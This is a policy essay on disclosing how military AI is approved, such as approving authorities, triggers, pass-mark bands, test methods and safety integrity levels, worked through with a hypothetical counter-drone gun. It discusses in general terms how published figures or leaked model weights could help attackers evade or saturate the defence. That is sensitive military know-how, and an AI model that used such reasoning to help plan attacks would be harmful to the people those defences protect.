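# Publishing How Military AI Is Bought and Approved Without Revealing Proprietary Details

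## What governments publish about approving military AI, and for whom

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, recommend targets, steer vehicles and, in some weapons, select and engage targets. Before such a system reaches a unit, officials must agree that the armed forces need it, that it works and that its use would be lawful. The rules for these decisions set out what a system must achieve, who must approve it and which systems need extra scrutiny.

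Suppliers keep source code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) secret, and states classify much of what their weapons can do. Looking at a system from the outside also reveals little. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that a fighter pilot can tip a wing to show the missiles under it, but nobody can see how an autonomous system's owner has programmed it. A government can, however, publish the rules by which it approves such systems. A rival still knows little about the weapon, but it can read how the weapon's owner decides what to build, buy and use.

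### Confidence-building measures and military AI

Publishing this kind of information is a confidence-building measure, a usually voluntary step that a state takes to lower the risk of conflict by making its intentions or conduct easier for others to judge. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their ships and set up regular consultations. Each navy could see whether the other followed the rules.

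The term "confidence-building measures" entered diplomatic language at the Helsinki conference of 1975, where 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a framing paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas (2022) explains that states can adopt such measures alone, in pairs or in larger groups. A state can publish its own approval rules without a partner, and there are precedents in other fields. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention file declarations of their relevant laws and regulations, though submissions have been scant and inconsistent, and European states share their national cybersecurity policies.

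Lawyers made the case for openness about autonomous weapons before specialists in confidence-building took it up. In April 2012, the American law professors Anderson and Waxman (2012) urged the United States in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* to resist its habit of secrecy about military technology. They thought a treaty ban unworkable, because autonomy would arrive in small steps and states would never agree on the point at which a weapon became forbidden. Instead, they wanted the United States to work out principles, policies and processes for its own weapons, then bring them to discussions with other countries. They argued that if it kept silent, others would settle what the world expected of such weapons.

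Anderson and Waxman mainly wanted the United States to explain its principles. The earliest explicit request to disclose the procedure itself appears to come from Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, in a report of April 2013. Heyns mainly called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots, but he also discussed Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges its parties to determine whether a new weapon would break international law when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it. States carry out these reviews internally and in good faith, and nobody can oblige them to disclose the results, so Heyns asked them to disclose at least the processes they follow "(if not the substantive outcomes)" and to be as open as possible about the metrics they use to test robotic systems. He commended the United States for Directive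 3000.09, its 2012 policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which names the levels of official approval that different weapons need.

The proposal covered only legal review, one of the approvals a system needs. Work on confidence-building measures widened it. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that measures from the Cold War offered a model for managing the risks of military AI. The following year Horowitz and Scharre listed possible measures, including publishing details of how a country tests military AI without revealing what particular systems can do. They took the idea from the United States, which promotes stringent legal reviews of weapons but does not share the reviews. They worried that governments might cut testing short for fear that a competitor would field its systems first. They also warned that an adversary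 might learn from the published details how to test better and so field better weapons. Sharing only the administrative process, and not the technical methods, would reduce that risk.

In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab brought companies, officials and academics together to discuss foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists measures that include crisis hotlines, the sharing of incident reports, joint exercises and system cards (documents in which a developer discloses a model's risks), but not the publication of acquisition rules. The workshop's contribution is its observation that private companies develop most of these models, so many measures will need companies as well as governments to take part.

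*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a longer 2024 UNIDIR report by Puscas with the same title as the framing paper, suggests that states publicise the steps of their legal reviews and the departments involved, while protecting sensitive information. Delegates at a UNIDIR workshop in May 2024 scored this suggestion on a scale from 1 to 4, giving it an average of 3.0 for political acceptability and 3.3 for expected impact. Paying to train other countries' reviewers scored slightly higher on both measures, and Puscas suggests that states may be less inclined to share information about their own processes. Publishing good practice in testing scored 3.5 for acceptability, but each state could choose which lessons to release. The scores come from one workshop and do not represent all states.

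### From requirement to modification

Approval is a series of decisions, which are easier to follow with an example, such as a hypothetical gun that defends a staffed base against drones. A program uses radar and cameras to sort flying objects into drones, aircraft and birds, and it aims the gun. In manual mode, the gun fires only at drones that an operator has selected. In automatic mode, it selects targets and fires without an operator's command, while the operator watches on a screen and can stop it.

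The army wants the automatic mode because a swarm may arrive faster than a person can choose targets. Real defences use automatic targeting for a similar reason. Anderson and Waxman note that modern American warships have long been able to target incoming missiles automatically, with people monitoring, because human decisions are too slow against several fast missiles at once. The obvious danger is that the gun will fire at something that isn't a threat, such as a friendly helicopter.

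Procurement of the gun begins with a requirement. Base commanders report that drones are getting past their defences, and the defence ministry agrees to pay for a remedy. This first approval receives little attention, although it may determine whether the gun needs an automatic mode.

During development, a supplier builds prototypes. Officials may have to approve this work before it starts, as Directive 3000.09 requires for certain autonomous weapons. Testers then check whether the gun meets its requirements and works in realistic conditions, and an official with authority over the programme decides whether their evidence is good enough.

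At purchase, the ministry selects a supplier and signs a contract. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, treats the contract as a critical point because it sets what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who answers for which failures. Lawyers should already have begun their review, since Article 36 applies from the study of a weapon through to its adoption. Fielding needs a further decision, which releases the gun to units and may limit where and in which mode they use it. The last stage is modification, when the supplier offers new software and an official has to decide whether the change is large enough to send the gun back through testing and approval.

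Ministries designed this sequence for hardware. Goussac and Boulanin give the example of the F-35 fighter, which began as a concept in the mid-1990s, with the first aircraft arriving in 2011. With AI, the stages often overlap and repeat. An update to the gun's classifier could change what the gun shoots at without changing any visible part, years after the officials who approved the gun had moved on. For this reason, CNAS (2024) recommends that test and evaluation continue over the whole life of a system. AI may also enter a weapon without a separate purchase, as an upgrade to existing equipment or as software that several systems share.

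Start-ups and technology companies new to the defence market now sell alongside established arms manufacturers, and may regard the details that testers need as trade secrets. Ministries are short of staff with the skills to question suppliers' claims. They are also in a hurry. In January 2026, for example, the US Secretary of War directed his department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how states apply their commitments on responsible AI within these faster processes, even after interviewing officials and holding a closed workshop. A foreign government or a member of parliament would probably find it at least as difficult.

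### Three kinds of disclosure

A government that wants to be more open without describing the gun itself can publish three kinds of information.

Minimum standards set what a system must achieve before anyone may approve it. For the gun, a standard might cap the share of friendly aircraft that the software mistakes for drones in trials, or specify the weather for those trials. Goussac and Boulanin want states to publish expectations this detailed, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds (how sure the software must be before it acts), documentation and testing protocols. A general promise that AI will be "reliable" is much easier to publish, but testers can't measure a system against it.

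Named approving authorities are the officials or bodies that must consent before a ministry may develop, buy or field a system. Naming the office is enough, because readers need to know how senior it is and whether it is independent of the people who want the weapon. They will draw different conclusions if a programme manager approves a gun's automatic mode than if a minister does.

A trigger is a stated property of a system, or of its use, that makes additional approval necessary. Anderson and Waxman recommend an early version in Lawfare's *A Policy Paper on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which calls for special scrutiny of systems that select and engage targets autonomously. Under that trigger, the gun would need the extra approval only for its automatic mode. Other triggers could depend on what the gun fires at (drones or people), where it stands, or whether an operator is watching. The wording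 matters because a ministry in a hurry has an incentive to design or describe a system so that it narrowly avoids the trigger.

These disclosures are more useful together. A list of senior approvers is of little use to readers who don't know which weapons those officials must approve. A published criterion for extra approval shows that the gun needs it, but not what requirements the gun must meet.

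### Four audiences

Rivals want to infer a weapon owner's intentions from how the weapon behaves. Possession alone tells them little, because the same general-purpose model can serve very different ends, as Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) observe in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*. Suppose the gun stands near a border and shoots down a neighbour's aircraft. The neighbour has to judge whether somebody ordered the shot or the software made a mistake. Horowitz and Scharre expect autonomous systems to make this ambiguity worse. If the neighbour already knew that the gun had an automatic mode, and that only a minister could extend that mode beyond base defence, it would have some reason to ask questions before retaliating. It would also like to know that the gun's owner does not skip tests, but it cannot watch officials approve a weapon as it can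 watch a warship's manoeuvres. *Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief on military AI, describes trust as a matter of clear claims, evidence and accountability. Published rules supply claims and show who is accountable, but a rival must find most of the evidence elsewhere.

Allies need to know whether the gun has met a standard they would accept for their own forces, because their soldiers may live on the base and their helicopters may fly over it. Anderson and Waxman also saw common standards as a help to joint operations. Allies can ask for a private briefing, so they depend less on publication than rivals do. But Shoker and colleagues note that allies sometimes hesitate to exchange information that might reveal how a military capability works. Published standards let them compare requirements without sharing those technical details.

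Legislatures and the public want to know who is responsible and whether the government follows its own rules. If the gun kills someone by mistake, a parliamentary committee can summon the official named as the approving authority and question them about the published standard. Publication can also help cautious officials inside a ministry, who can cite the document when colleagues press them to move faster. But Horowitz and Scharre warn that publishing principles plainly at odds with a state's conduct damages its credibility and may weaken the norm itself.

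Suppliers use the same documents to learn what to build, what to test and what paperwork to hand over, preferably before they spend money on a design. Goussac and Boulanin think clear published expectations will spare companies costly redesign and both sides repeated requests for documents. The interest is mutual. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936* (2024), its policy on dependable AI, acknowledges that the ministry needs assurance about commercial products, and that its access to AI depends partly on whether companies and academics trust it to use the technology responsibly.

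Of the four audiences, suppliers need the most detail, and that detail is awkward to publish. If a government publishes an error rate precise enough for engineers to design to, an attacker could also use it to work out how many drones to send.

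## What can be disclosed and what is held back

One way to limit this danger is to publish a rule and hold back the data that officials produce when they apply it. For the gun, the rule might require an independent unit to test the automatic mode against drones, birds and friendly aircraft, and a minister to approve the results. The data would include how many helicopters the software mistook for drones, and in what light and weather. Publishing the rule would show how the army makes decisions without releasing data on a particular weapon and its weaknesses. The same rule could cover every similar gun the army buys.

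The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is a rule of this kind. Its front page is marked "Cleared for public release". A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. In early December, the 2023 text was still the latest public version.

Rules can also go unpublished even when they contain nothing technical. In November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued a five-page memo on how his department buys and fields counter-drone weapons, which would include an American version of the gun. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the new version from a copy that an anonymous source confirmed as authentic. Under the memo, completed legal reviews go to the department's general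 counsel through the legal adviser of a counter-drone task force, and officials must record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". Neither instruction would help anyone attack a base, but an outsider could learn from them how much pressure approvers are under.

Some information is both a rule and data. A pass mark, for instance, is part of a rule, but it is also a number about the weapon. A government therefore has to decide separately whether to disclose each kind of information.

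### Eight kinds of information

A published approval procedure shows readers how senior and independent the approvers are. Suppliers lose nothing from its publication, and an enemy gains little beyond a list of offices worth spying on and a rough idea of how long an upgrade takes.

A description of the test method becomes more sensitive as it gets more detailed. If the army announces that its testers fly helicopters past the gun at night, and that they don't report to the programme manager, readers can judge whether the trials resemble real use. A complete list of scenarios would also show attackers what wasn't tested. If no trial included drones flying low over water, an attacker would try that first. The supplier may own the simulator that generates the scenarios, and would not want competitors to have it.

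The pass mark is the part of the rule that best shows how strict a government is, and the hardest to publish safely. Suppose the gun must stop 95% of incoming drones, and does exactly that. If each drone's fate is independent of the others, an attacker who sends 45 has a 90% chance of getting at least one through. Publishing a pass mark for decoys could be worse. If the gun must ignore any decoy whose radar signature differs from a real drone's by more than a tenth, the attacker knows how good a decoy has to be to draw fire and use up ammunition. Even a cap on mistakes about friendly aircraft could help an attacker, because a very low cap suggests that the gun is set to fire cautiously, which is a reason to disguise drones as something friendly.

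The usual solution is for a government to publish a band or a process requirement instead. With a band of 90% to 99%, the attacker in the example would need 22 drones at one end and about 230 at the other, which is a poor basis for planning. A process requirement contains no number. It might require an independent team to build decoys with full knowledge of the gun's design, and to keep improving them until the trials end. But outsiders can't tell a strict pass mark from a lax one within the same band, and a demanding process can still end in a low score. A band seems a fair compromise for the share of drones stopped. For decoys, the process requirement is safer, because the enemy could use almost any published figure as a specification.

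Test results show whether the gun met the standard and by how much. An enemy would look for the conditions in which it failed, and a competitor would quote the same failures to the next customer. A short finding, such as "met the standard in daylight, did not meet it at night", gives the public much of the value of the results, but even a short finding needs careful wording, because this one would also tell an attacker when to attack.

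Some operating limits are set by policy, such as a rule that the automatic mode may fire only at uncrewed aircraft and only in defence of a staffed base. Publishing these lets a neighbouring state recognise a breach. Other limits are technical, such as the rainfall at which the cameras stop working. These are held back because an attacker who knew them could wait for enough rain, and because the supplier would rather not have its product's limits made public.

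Publishing the training data would let an expert check whether it included the helicopters that fly near the base. It would also show an enemy which drones were missing, and the images could reveal how well the sensors perform. The supplier would lose exclusive use of images it paid people to gather and label. Publishing only a description of the data, listing broad types of aircraft and the years covered, preserves some of the benefit and does much less harm.

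Model weights should stay secret. An enemy with a copy could run the classifier on its own computers and alter a drone's shape and paint until the software classified it as a bird, and the gun's owner would have no warning. Publishing the weights would also give away the supplier's product. Ordinary readers would gain almost nothing from them, and even specialists could not use them to settle whether the gun was safe. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that methods for interpreting a model's inner workings do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

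If the supplier is named, the public can learn who is responsible for defects and whether the company has a record of them. An enemy can also learn whose network to break into and which other products may share the same software. The company may face protests or lose staff, though its name is often already public from the contract announcement.

A ministry may not have all of these items to disclose. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* questions whether the Pentagon itself can get the data it needs to monitor some proprietary systems. Goussac and Boulanin list commercial sensitivities among the problems in responsible procurement that still need work. A contract that gives the ministry access to test data would at least let officials check a supplier's claims, even if they could publish only the conclusion.

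### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms control poses a similar problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that before states will agree to limit their weapons, monitoring must reveal enough to assure one side that the other is complying (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal (the security requirement).

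Their model has one state that may arm and another that watches it. Each attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success is immediately visible to both sides, while the watching state detects a failed attempt with probability *τ*. The first state will not cheat in secret if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *δ* discounts future gains, *S* is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both states an arms race or war, and *G* is the benefit of arming successfully, compared with the punishment for cheating. The left side is the reward the state could lose, multiplied by the chance the other state finds out. The right side is the net gain it expects from an attempt.

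Suppose there is no discounting, *k* is 1, *G* is 50 and *S* is 20. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the condition requires the watching state to detect at least 11% of failed attempts. If the chance of success is 20%, it must detect at least 31%. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need closer monitoring. The security requirement limits openness, since each additional inspection may make an attack more attractive. If that limit is below the minimum for transparency, no deal is possible.

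Coe and Vaynman use this result to explain why Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s even after it had suspended its weapons programmes. Iraq's government believed that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which spies could monitor without inspections.

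The trade-off is most severe when other secrets are "colocated" with what inspectors need to see. This is a serious problem for the gun, because an inspector who examined its software for a forbidden firing mode would also see how it recognises drones. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical from outside although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart with a neutron detector, but no comparable instrument exists for AI.

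Publishing only procedures involves no agreed limit, so there are no violations to detect. The security requirement is also easy to meet, because a list of approving offices can be published without exposing anything that would help an attacker. However, Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of monitoring and warn that readers may infer undisclosed facts from them. If a ministry added an approval route for swarms of armed drones, its rivals would conclude that someone was building one.

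The transparency requirement is harder to satisfy, because a rival still cannot check whether officials follow the procedure. Procedures are safe to publish because they reveal little about the weapon, but this also limits what a rival can learn from them. Once a government adds evidence that it follows its own rules, it again has to trade transparency against secrecy. It can still choose evidence that reveals little about the weapon, such as the date of a review or the number of systems that officials sent back for more work. Whether such modest disclosures can persuade a rival is a question for the theory of credible signals. States do sometimes accept limited monitoring. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval can lead rivals who had relied on informal understandings to hedge by making lightly monitored agreements.

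### How the United States withholds information

Classification is the strongest of the American tools. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, set out three levels according to the harm that disclosure could do to national security: confidential for damage, secret for serious damage and top secret for exceptionally grave damage. Hundreds of specially designated officials make the original decisions to classify information. According to an Air Force notice, error rates are high and over-classification is frequent, as Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a trial of AI tools that may eventually become its reference for these decisions. For the gun, officials would probably classify the detection range and the detailed test results.

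Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a label for unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect, including, among other things, a supplier's proprietary details. In July 2026 POGO's *The Bunker* (2026), a newsletter from the Project On Government Oversight, reported that the Pentagon had blocked the release of an annual report on the F-35 fighter by labelling all of it CUI. The report was written by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress and had not had a review blocked this way in two decades of reporting on the F-35.

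An unclassified document is not necessarily public. Technical documents can carry distribution statements, which are letter codes that specify who may have them. Statement A permits public release, and the others restrict a document to narrower groups. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unfunded Priorities for the Small Business Innovation Research* (2025), a report to Congress, has both "UNCLASSIFIED" and Statement C on its cover. Statement C limits the report to government agencies and their contractors.

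The public can request unpublished records under the Freedom of Information Act. One exemption allows agencies to withhold classified records. Another, Exemption 4, protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from others. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court removed the requirement that companies show disclosure would do them substantial competitive harm. Commercial information now counts as confidential if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

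The gun's supplier could almost certainly protect its model weights and training data in this way, and perhaps the error rates it measured in its own laboratory. The exemption is hard to apply to the army's approval procedure, because no company supplied it. A CUI label is not enough to justify refusing a request either, because the agency still needs one of the Act's exemptions.

### Public and controlled test reports

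The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) assesses whether major weapons work in realistic conditions before they go into full production. Congress created it in 1983, partly because M16 rifles had jammed in Vietnam. The director reports every year to Congress and the defence secretary. Under the U.S. Code, if the director submits a classified or controlled report, he or she must at the same time give Congress a version that "is unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls".

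The reference to controlled reports was added by a 2022 amendment, recorded in the notes to the U.S. Code. Before that, the law required an unclassified version only if the original was classified, so it did not clearly cover reports marked CUI. In 2021 the office planned to restrict some of the information it had been publishing, and a POGO analyst quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs raising transparency concerns* (2021) feared a "watered down" report.

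The dispute returned on 30 July 2026, when the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to read them, as Defense News reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the department explained that adversaries could use AI to assemble unclassified data points into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Two members of Congress objected in a letter that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published in August. They noted that the reports were all unclassified and asked what justified withholding them. POGO considers the removal an apparent breach of the law because another statute requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress on a public website.

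Aggregation is a real risk. An attacker could learn from one report that the gun performs worse at dusk, from another that its radar needs a long restart, and from a third that a particular base has only one, then combine these details to plan an attack. AI makes it easier to search thousands of pages for such combinations. But the removal did little to reduce the risk. POGO found that many files were still available at their old addresses on 17 August, and it copied them to its own site. Foreign intelligence services have had 25 years to do the same. Restricting access could protect future reports, but an official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft would not say whether they will be public. The latest public report is DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from March.

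The office could also address the concern about aggregation more narrowly, by moving the details that make up a profile to the controlled version and leaving its overall judgement of each weapon in the public version, which the law already provides for.

Both versions can include only what has been found. A 2025 reorganisation cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to the GAO audit cited in the letter. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to give the office more work, and its draft defence bill would charge it with ensuring that autonomous and AI systems work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

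### Partial disclosure

A classified annex keeps sensitive material in a separate document so that a government can publish the rest. The public may learn very little about what is done under the annex. In December 2025 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2025) appeared online as a title, a date, a report number and a notice that no redacted version was available. The title shows that a Senate committee had ordered the evaluation in a classified annex to the annual defence bill. From this listing, readers can tell that an evaluation took place, and legislators can identify the report to request.

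Officials can disclose more in confidential briefings, including the exact pass mark and the failures, because the people they brief have clearance. But legislators cannot repeat what they hear to voters, who have to trust their judgement. Briefing allies also risks leaks. In Lawrence's report, Josh Wallin, a defence specialist at CNAS, raised the possibility that an adversary might obtain American information through an ally with weaker cybersecurity.

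A ministry can share summaries with everyone if it removes the numbers, but these summaries depend on honest wording. "Performed well in most conditions" could describe almost any weapon. The ministry can leave less room for misleading wording by choosing a few phrases in advance, assigning each a private numerical range, and using them for every system. Readers could then see that one gun "met the standard" while another "met it with restrictions", without knowing the scores.

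### An approval notice for the base-defence gun

The Pentagon discloses little about individual reviews under Directive 3000.09, so the notice below is invented. It fits on one page and assumes that the army has tested the gun and wants to send it to its bases.

| Entry | Text of the notice | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Gun for defending staffed bases against drones, with manual and automatic modes | Neighbours can see the gun but not its modes |
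| Decision | Approved for fielding on 1 March, for two years | A legislator can check that approval came before use |
| Approving authority | Minister for defence procurement, after advice from the independent test unit | The public knows whom to hold responsible |
| Trigger | The automatic mode selects and engages targets without an operator's command | Readers see why the decision went to a minister |
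| Permitted use | Automatic mode only against uncrewed aircraft, only in defence of a staffed base, and only while an operator can stop it | A rival can compare an incident with a stated limit |
| Minimum standard | The required share of drones stopped lies between 90% and 99% | Readers get a measure of strictness that is too vague for planning an attack |
| Testing | Day and night trials in mixed air traffic, with decoys from an independent team; the gun met the standard | Readers can judge whether the trials were realistic |
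| Legal review | Completed before purchase | Other states can see that lawyers took part in time |
| Supplier | Name of the company | The contract announcement has already named it |
| Changes | New approval needed before retrained software enters service or permitted use widens | An update cannot quietly change what the gun shoots at |
| Withheld | Exact scores, test scenarios and technical limits; the parliamentary defence committee holds the full file | Readers know what is missing and who can see it |

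The minimum standard could also include a safety integrity level for the function that lets the operator stop the gun. This level specifies how rarely the function may fail, which is of little use to someone designing a decoy.

The notice omits the number of guns and the bases that will receive them, because an attacker could use both to choose a target. It also omits the weights and training data, which need not go to the committee either if the test unit has had enough access to check the supplier's claims. Whether to publish the rate at which the gun mistakes friendly aircraft for drones was harder to decide. Allied pilots have a strong interest in that figure, but it would also interest anyone who wants to disguise a drone. The army could give allies the exact figure in a confidential briefing before their helicopters fly near the base.

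The timing of a notice can also reveal information. If the army published a new notice a week after a raid, the attackers could infer that they had found a weakness and that the army had rushed to fix it. Publishing all new and amended notices together twice a year would hide the connection, but readers could wait up to six months to learn that the gun had changed.

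## Safety integrity levels as published minimum standards

A government that wants to publish a band instead of an exact pass mark can use the bands in IEC 61508, which engineers already know. This International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard covers electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as the controls that close a valve before a pipe bursts. Its four safety integrity levels (SILs) run from SIL 1, the least strict, to SIL 4, and each allows a tenfold range of failure rates.

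A safety integrity level applies to a safety function, which is an action that prevents a particular accident. The base-defence gun, for instance, has to hold its fire when a friendly aircraft comes within range. An enemy who knew the level for that function would learn very little about how many drones the gun can stop.

### From a hazard to a level

Engineers start with the hazard, which here is the gun firing on a friendly aircraft. They then need the tolerable rate, which is how often the ministry would accept the accident, and the demand rate, which is how often the safety function is needed to prevent it. Dividing the tolerable rate by the demand rate gives the maximum fraction of those times that the function may fail. A table converts that fraction into a safety integrity level.

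The IEC's formula, reproduced in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, is

*h* = *d* × PFD

Here *h* is the rate of accidents, *d* is the demand rate and PFD is the average probability of failure on demand.

In this hypothetical example, a friendly aircraft enters the gun's arc once every two years on average, and the gun would fire at it if the hold-fire function failed. The demand rate is then 0.5 a year. The ministry will accept one such shot in 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year. The function's probability of failure on demand (PFD) can therefore be at most 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, or two failures per thousand encounters, which falls within SIL 2.

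The on-demand bands in this table come from *SIL Calculations* (2024), a presentation by the 61508 Association, an industry group. The hourly bands come from a poster by PR electronics, an equipment maker.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
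| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The hourly column is for functions in frequent or constant use. Pepperl+Fuchs, a sensor manufacturer, puts the dividing line at one demand a year. Above that rate, engineers compare the tolerable accident rate directly with the table. Suppose the army moves the gun to a busier base, where a friendly helicopter passes every day. The tolerable rate of 0.001 a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is SIL 2 again. But the function must now fail in no more than about three encounters in a million. The gun would have the same published level at both bases, although its safety function would have to be about 700 times more reliable per encounter at the busier one.

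IEC 61508 does not settle how many accidents are tolerable. The draft of its next edition, outlined in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, leaves the choice of level for each industry to people who know its risks. Somebody in the ministry has to decide that one shot at a friendly aircraft in 1,000 years is acceptable and one in 100 is not. The estimate of demand matters just as much. If planners expected a friendly aircraft only once in ten years, the permitted failure probability for the same gun and the same tolerable rate would rise to 0.01, where SIL 1 begins.

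According to the IEC text that Omron reproduces, the formula also works only if the safety function is independent enough of whatever creates the danger. A single classifier that both picks the gun's targets and recognises friendly aircraft doesn't meet this condition. If it mistakes a friendly helicopter for a drone, the same mistake makes the helicopter a target and removes the reason to hold fire. A separate check, such as a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, comes closer to meeting the condition.

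### How many trials a level requires

Testers could try to show by trial alone that the hold-fire function meets its limit of 0.002. If the function fails with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers want this chance to be no more than 5% for a function that is right at the limit, so that a worse one would rarely pass. The number of trials they need is

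*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a limit of 0.002, this comes to about 1,500 trials without a failure. For 0.0001, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, it is about 30,000. At 20 helicopter passes a day, 1,500 trials take 75 days and 30,000 take more than four years.

Good products can also easily fail the test. A function that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of completing 1,500 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate would have to be almost 30 times lower than the limit. Testers can plan to permit one failure, but they then need about 2,370 trials for the same confidence. A supplier whose gun fails on trial 1,400 has a strong incentive to argue that the failure shouldn't count.

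At the busy base, testing to the hourly limit would take about 3,000 years on one gun, or 30 years on a hundred guns. Engineers therefore calculate the reliability of hardware from the failure rates of its parts. Software has no comparable failure rates because it does not wear out. Its defects are present from the first day and cause a failure whenever an input triggers them. For software, IEC 61508 relies mostly on methods of specifying, writing and checking programs, which become stricter at higher safety integrity levels.

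The arithmetic also depends on the trials being a random sample of the encounters the gun will have. Suppose that a tenth of real encounters happen in fog, where the function fails 5% of the time, and that it never fails in clear weather. The overall failure probability is 0.005, well above the limit, but a gun tested only in clear weather would pass all 1,500 trials. Ten passes by one helicopter in an afternoon, with the same light and pilot, also provide less evidence than ten passes on different days.

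Retraining weakens the evidence again, because the trials tested one version of the classifier and a new version may fail on aircraft that the old one recognised. Strictly, the count of trials goes back to zero, so a supplier that releases an update every month would need 75 days of flying for each one. Testers can fly fewer new trials if they also run recordings of the old ones through the new software overnight. This works only if the developers have never had the recordings. Once they have trained the classifier on them, or adjusted it until it passed, a perfect score shows little about how the classifier will handle the next helicopter.

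### Grading software by harm and control

The US military standard for system safety, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), grades software by how much harm an accident could do and how much control the software has. It does not require a failure probability, which it describes as "difficult at best" to determine. Programmers generally write software for one application, so there is no history of failures to draw on.

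Severity has four categories. A catastrophic accident could kill someone, disable them permanently and totally, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. Marginal accidents could make someone miss a day of work, and negligible ones do less harm. Engineers combine the severity category with a control category to find a criticality index.

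| Control that the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: no planned way to detect a fault and intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene, or an operator must act at once on what the software displays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant: a person or another system must complete the command, or the software informs critical decisions, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
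| 4. Influential: the software informs an operator, who need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour. At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops code analysis, and index 3 drops design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety testing. At index 5, safety engineers have concluded that the software cannot affect safety, and no further work is necessary.

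Shooting down a helicopter is catastrophic. In automatic mode, the gun's software belongs in category 1 if no one would have time to stop it, or category 2 if an independent mechanism has time to intervene. Both categories lead to index 1. In manual mode, an operator has to complete the command, so with enough independent backups the software could fall to category 3 and index 2. The supplier could then skip only the code analysis.

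The labels can confuse readers of Directive 3000.09. A gun that fires on its own could count as "semi-autonomous" under the standard if an independent mechanism can stop it in time. Under the directive, it is an autonomous weapon system because it selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator.

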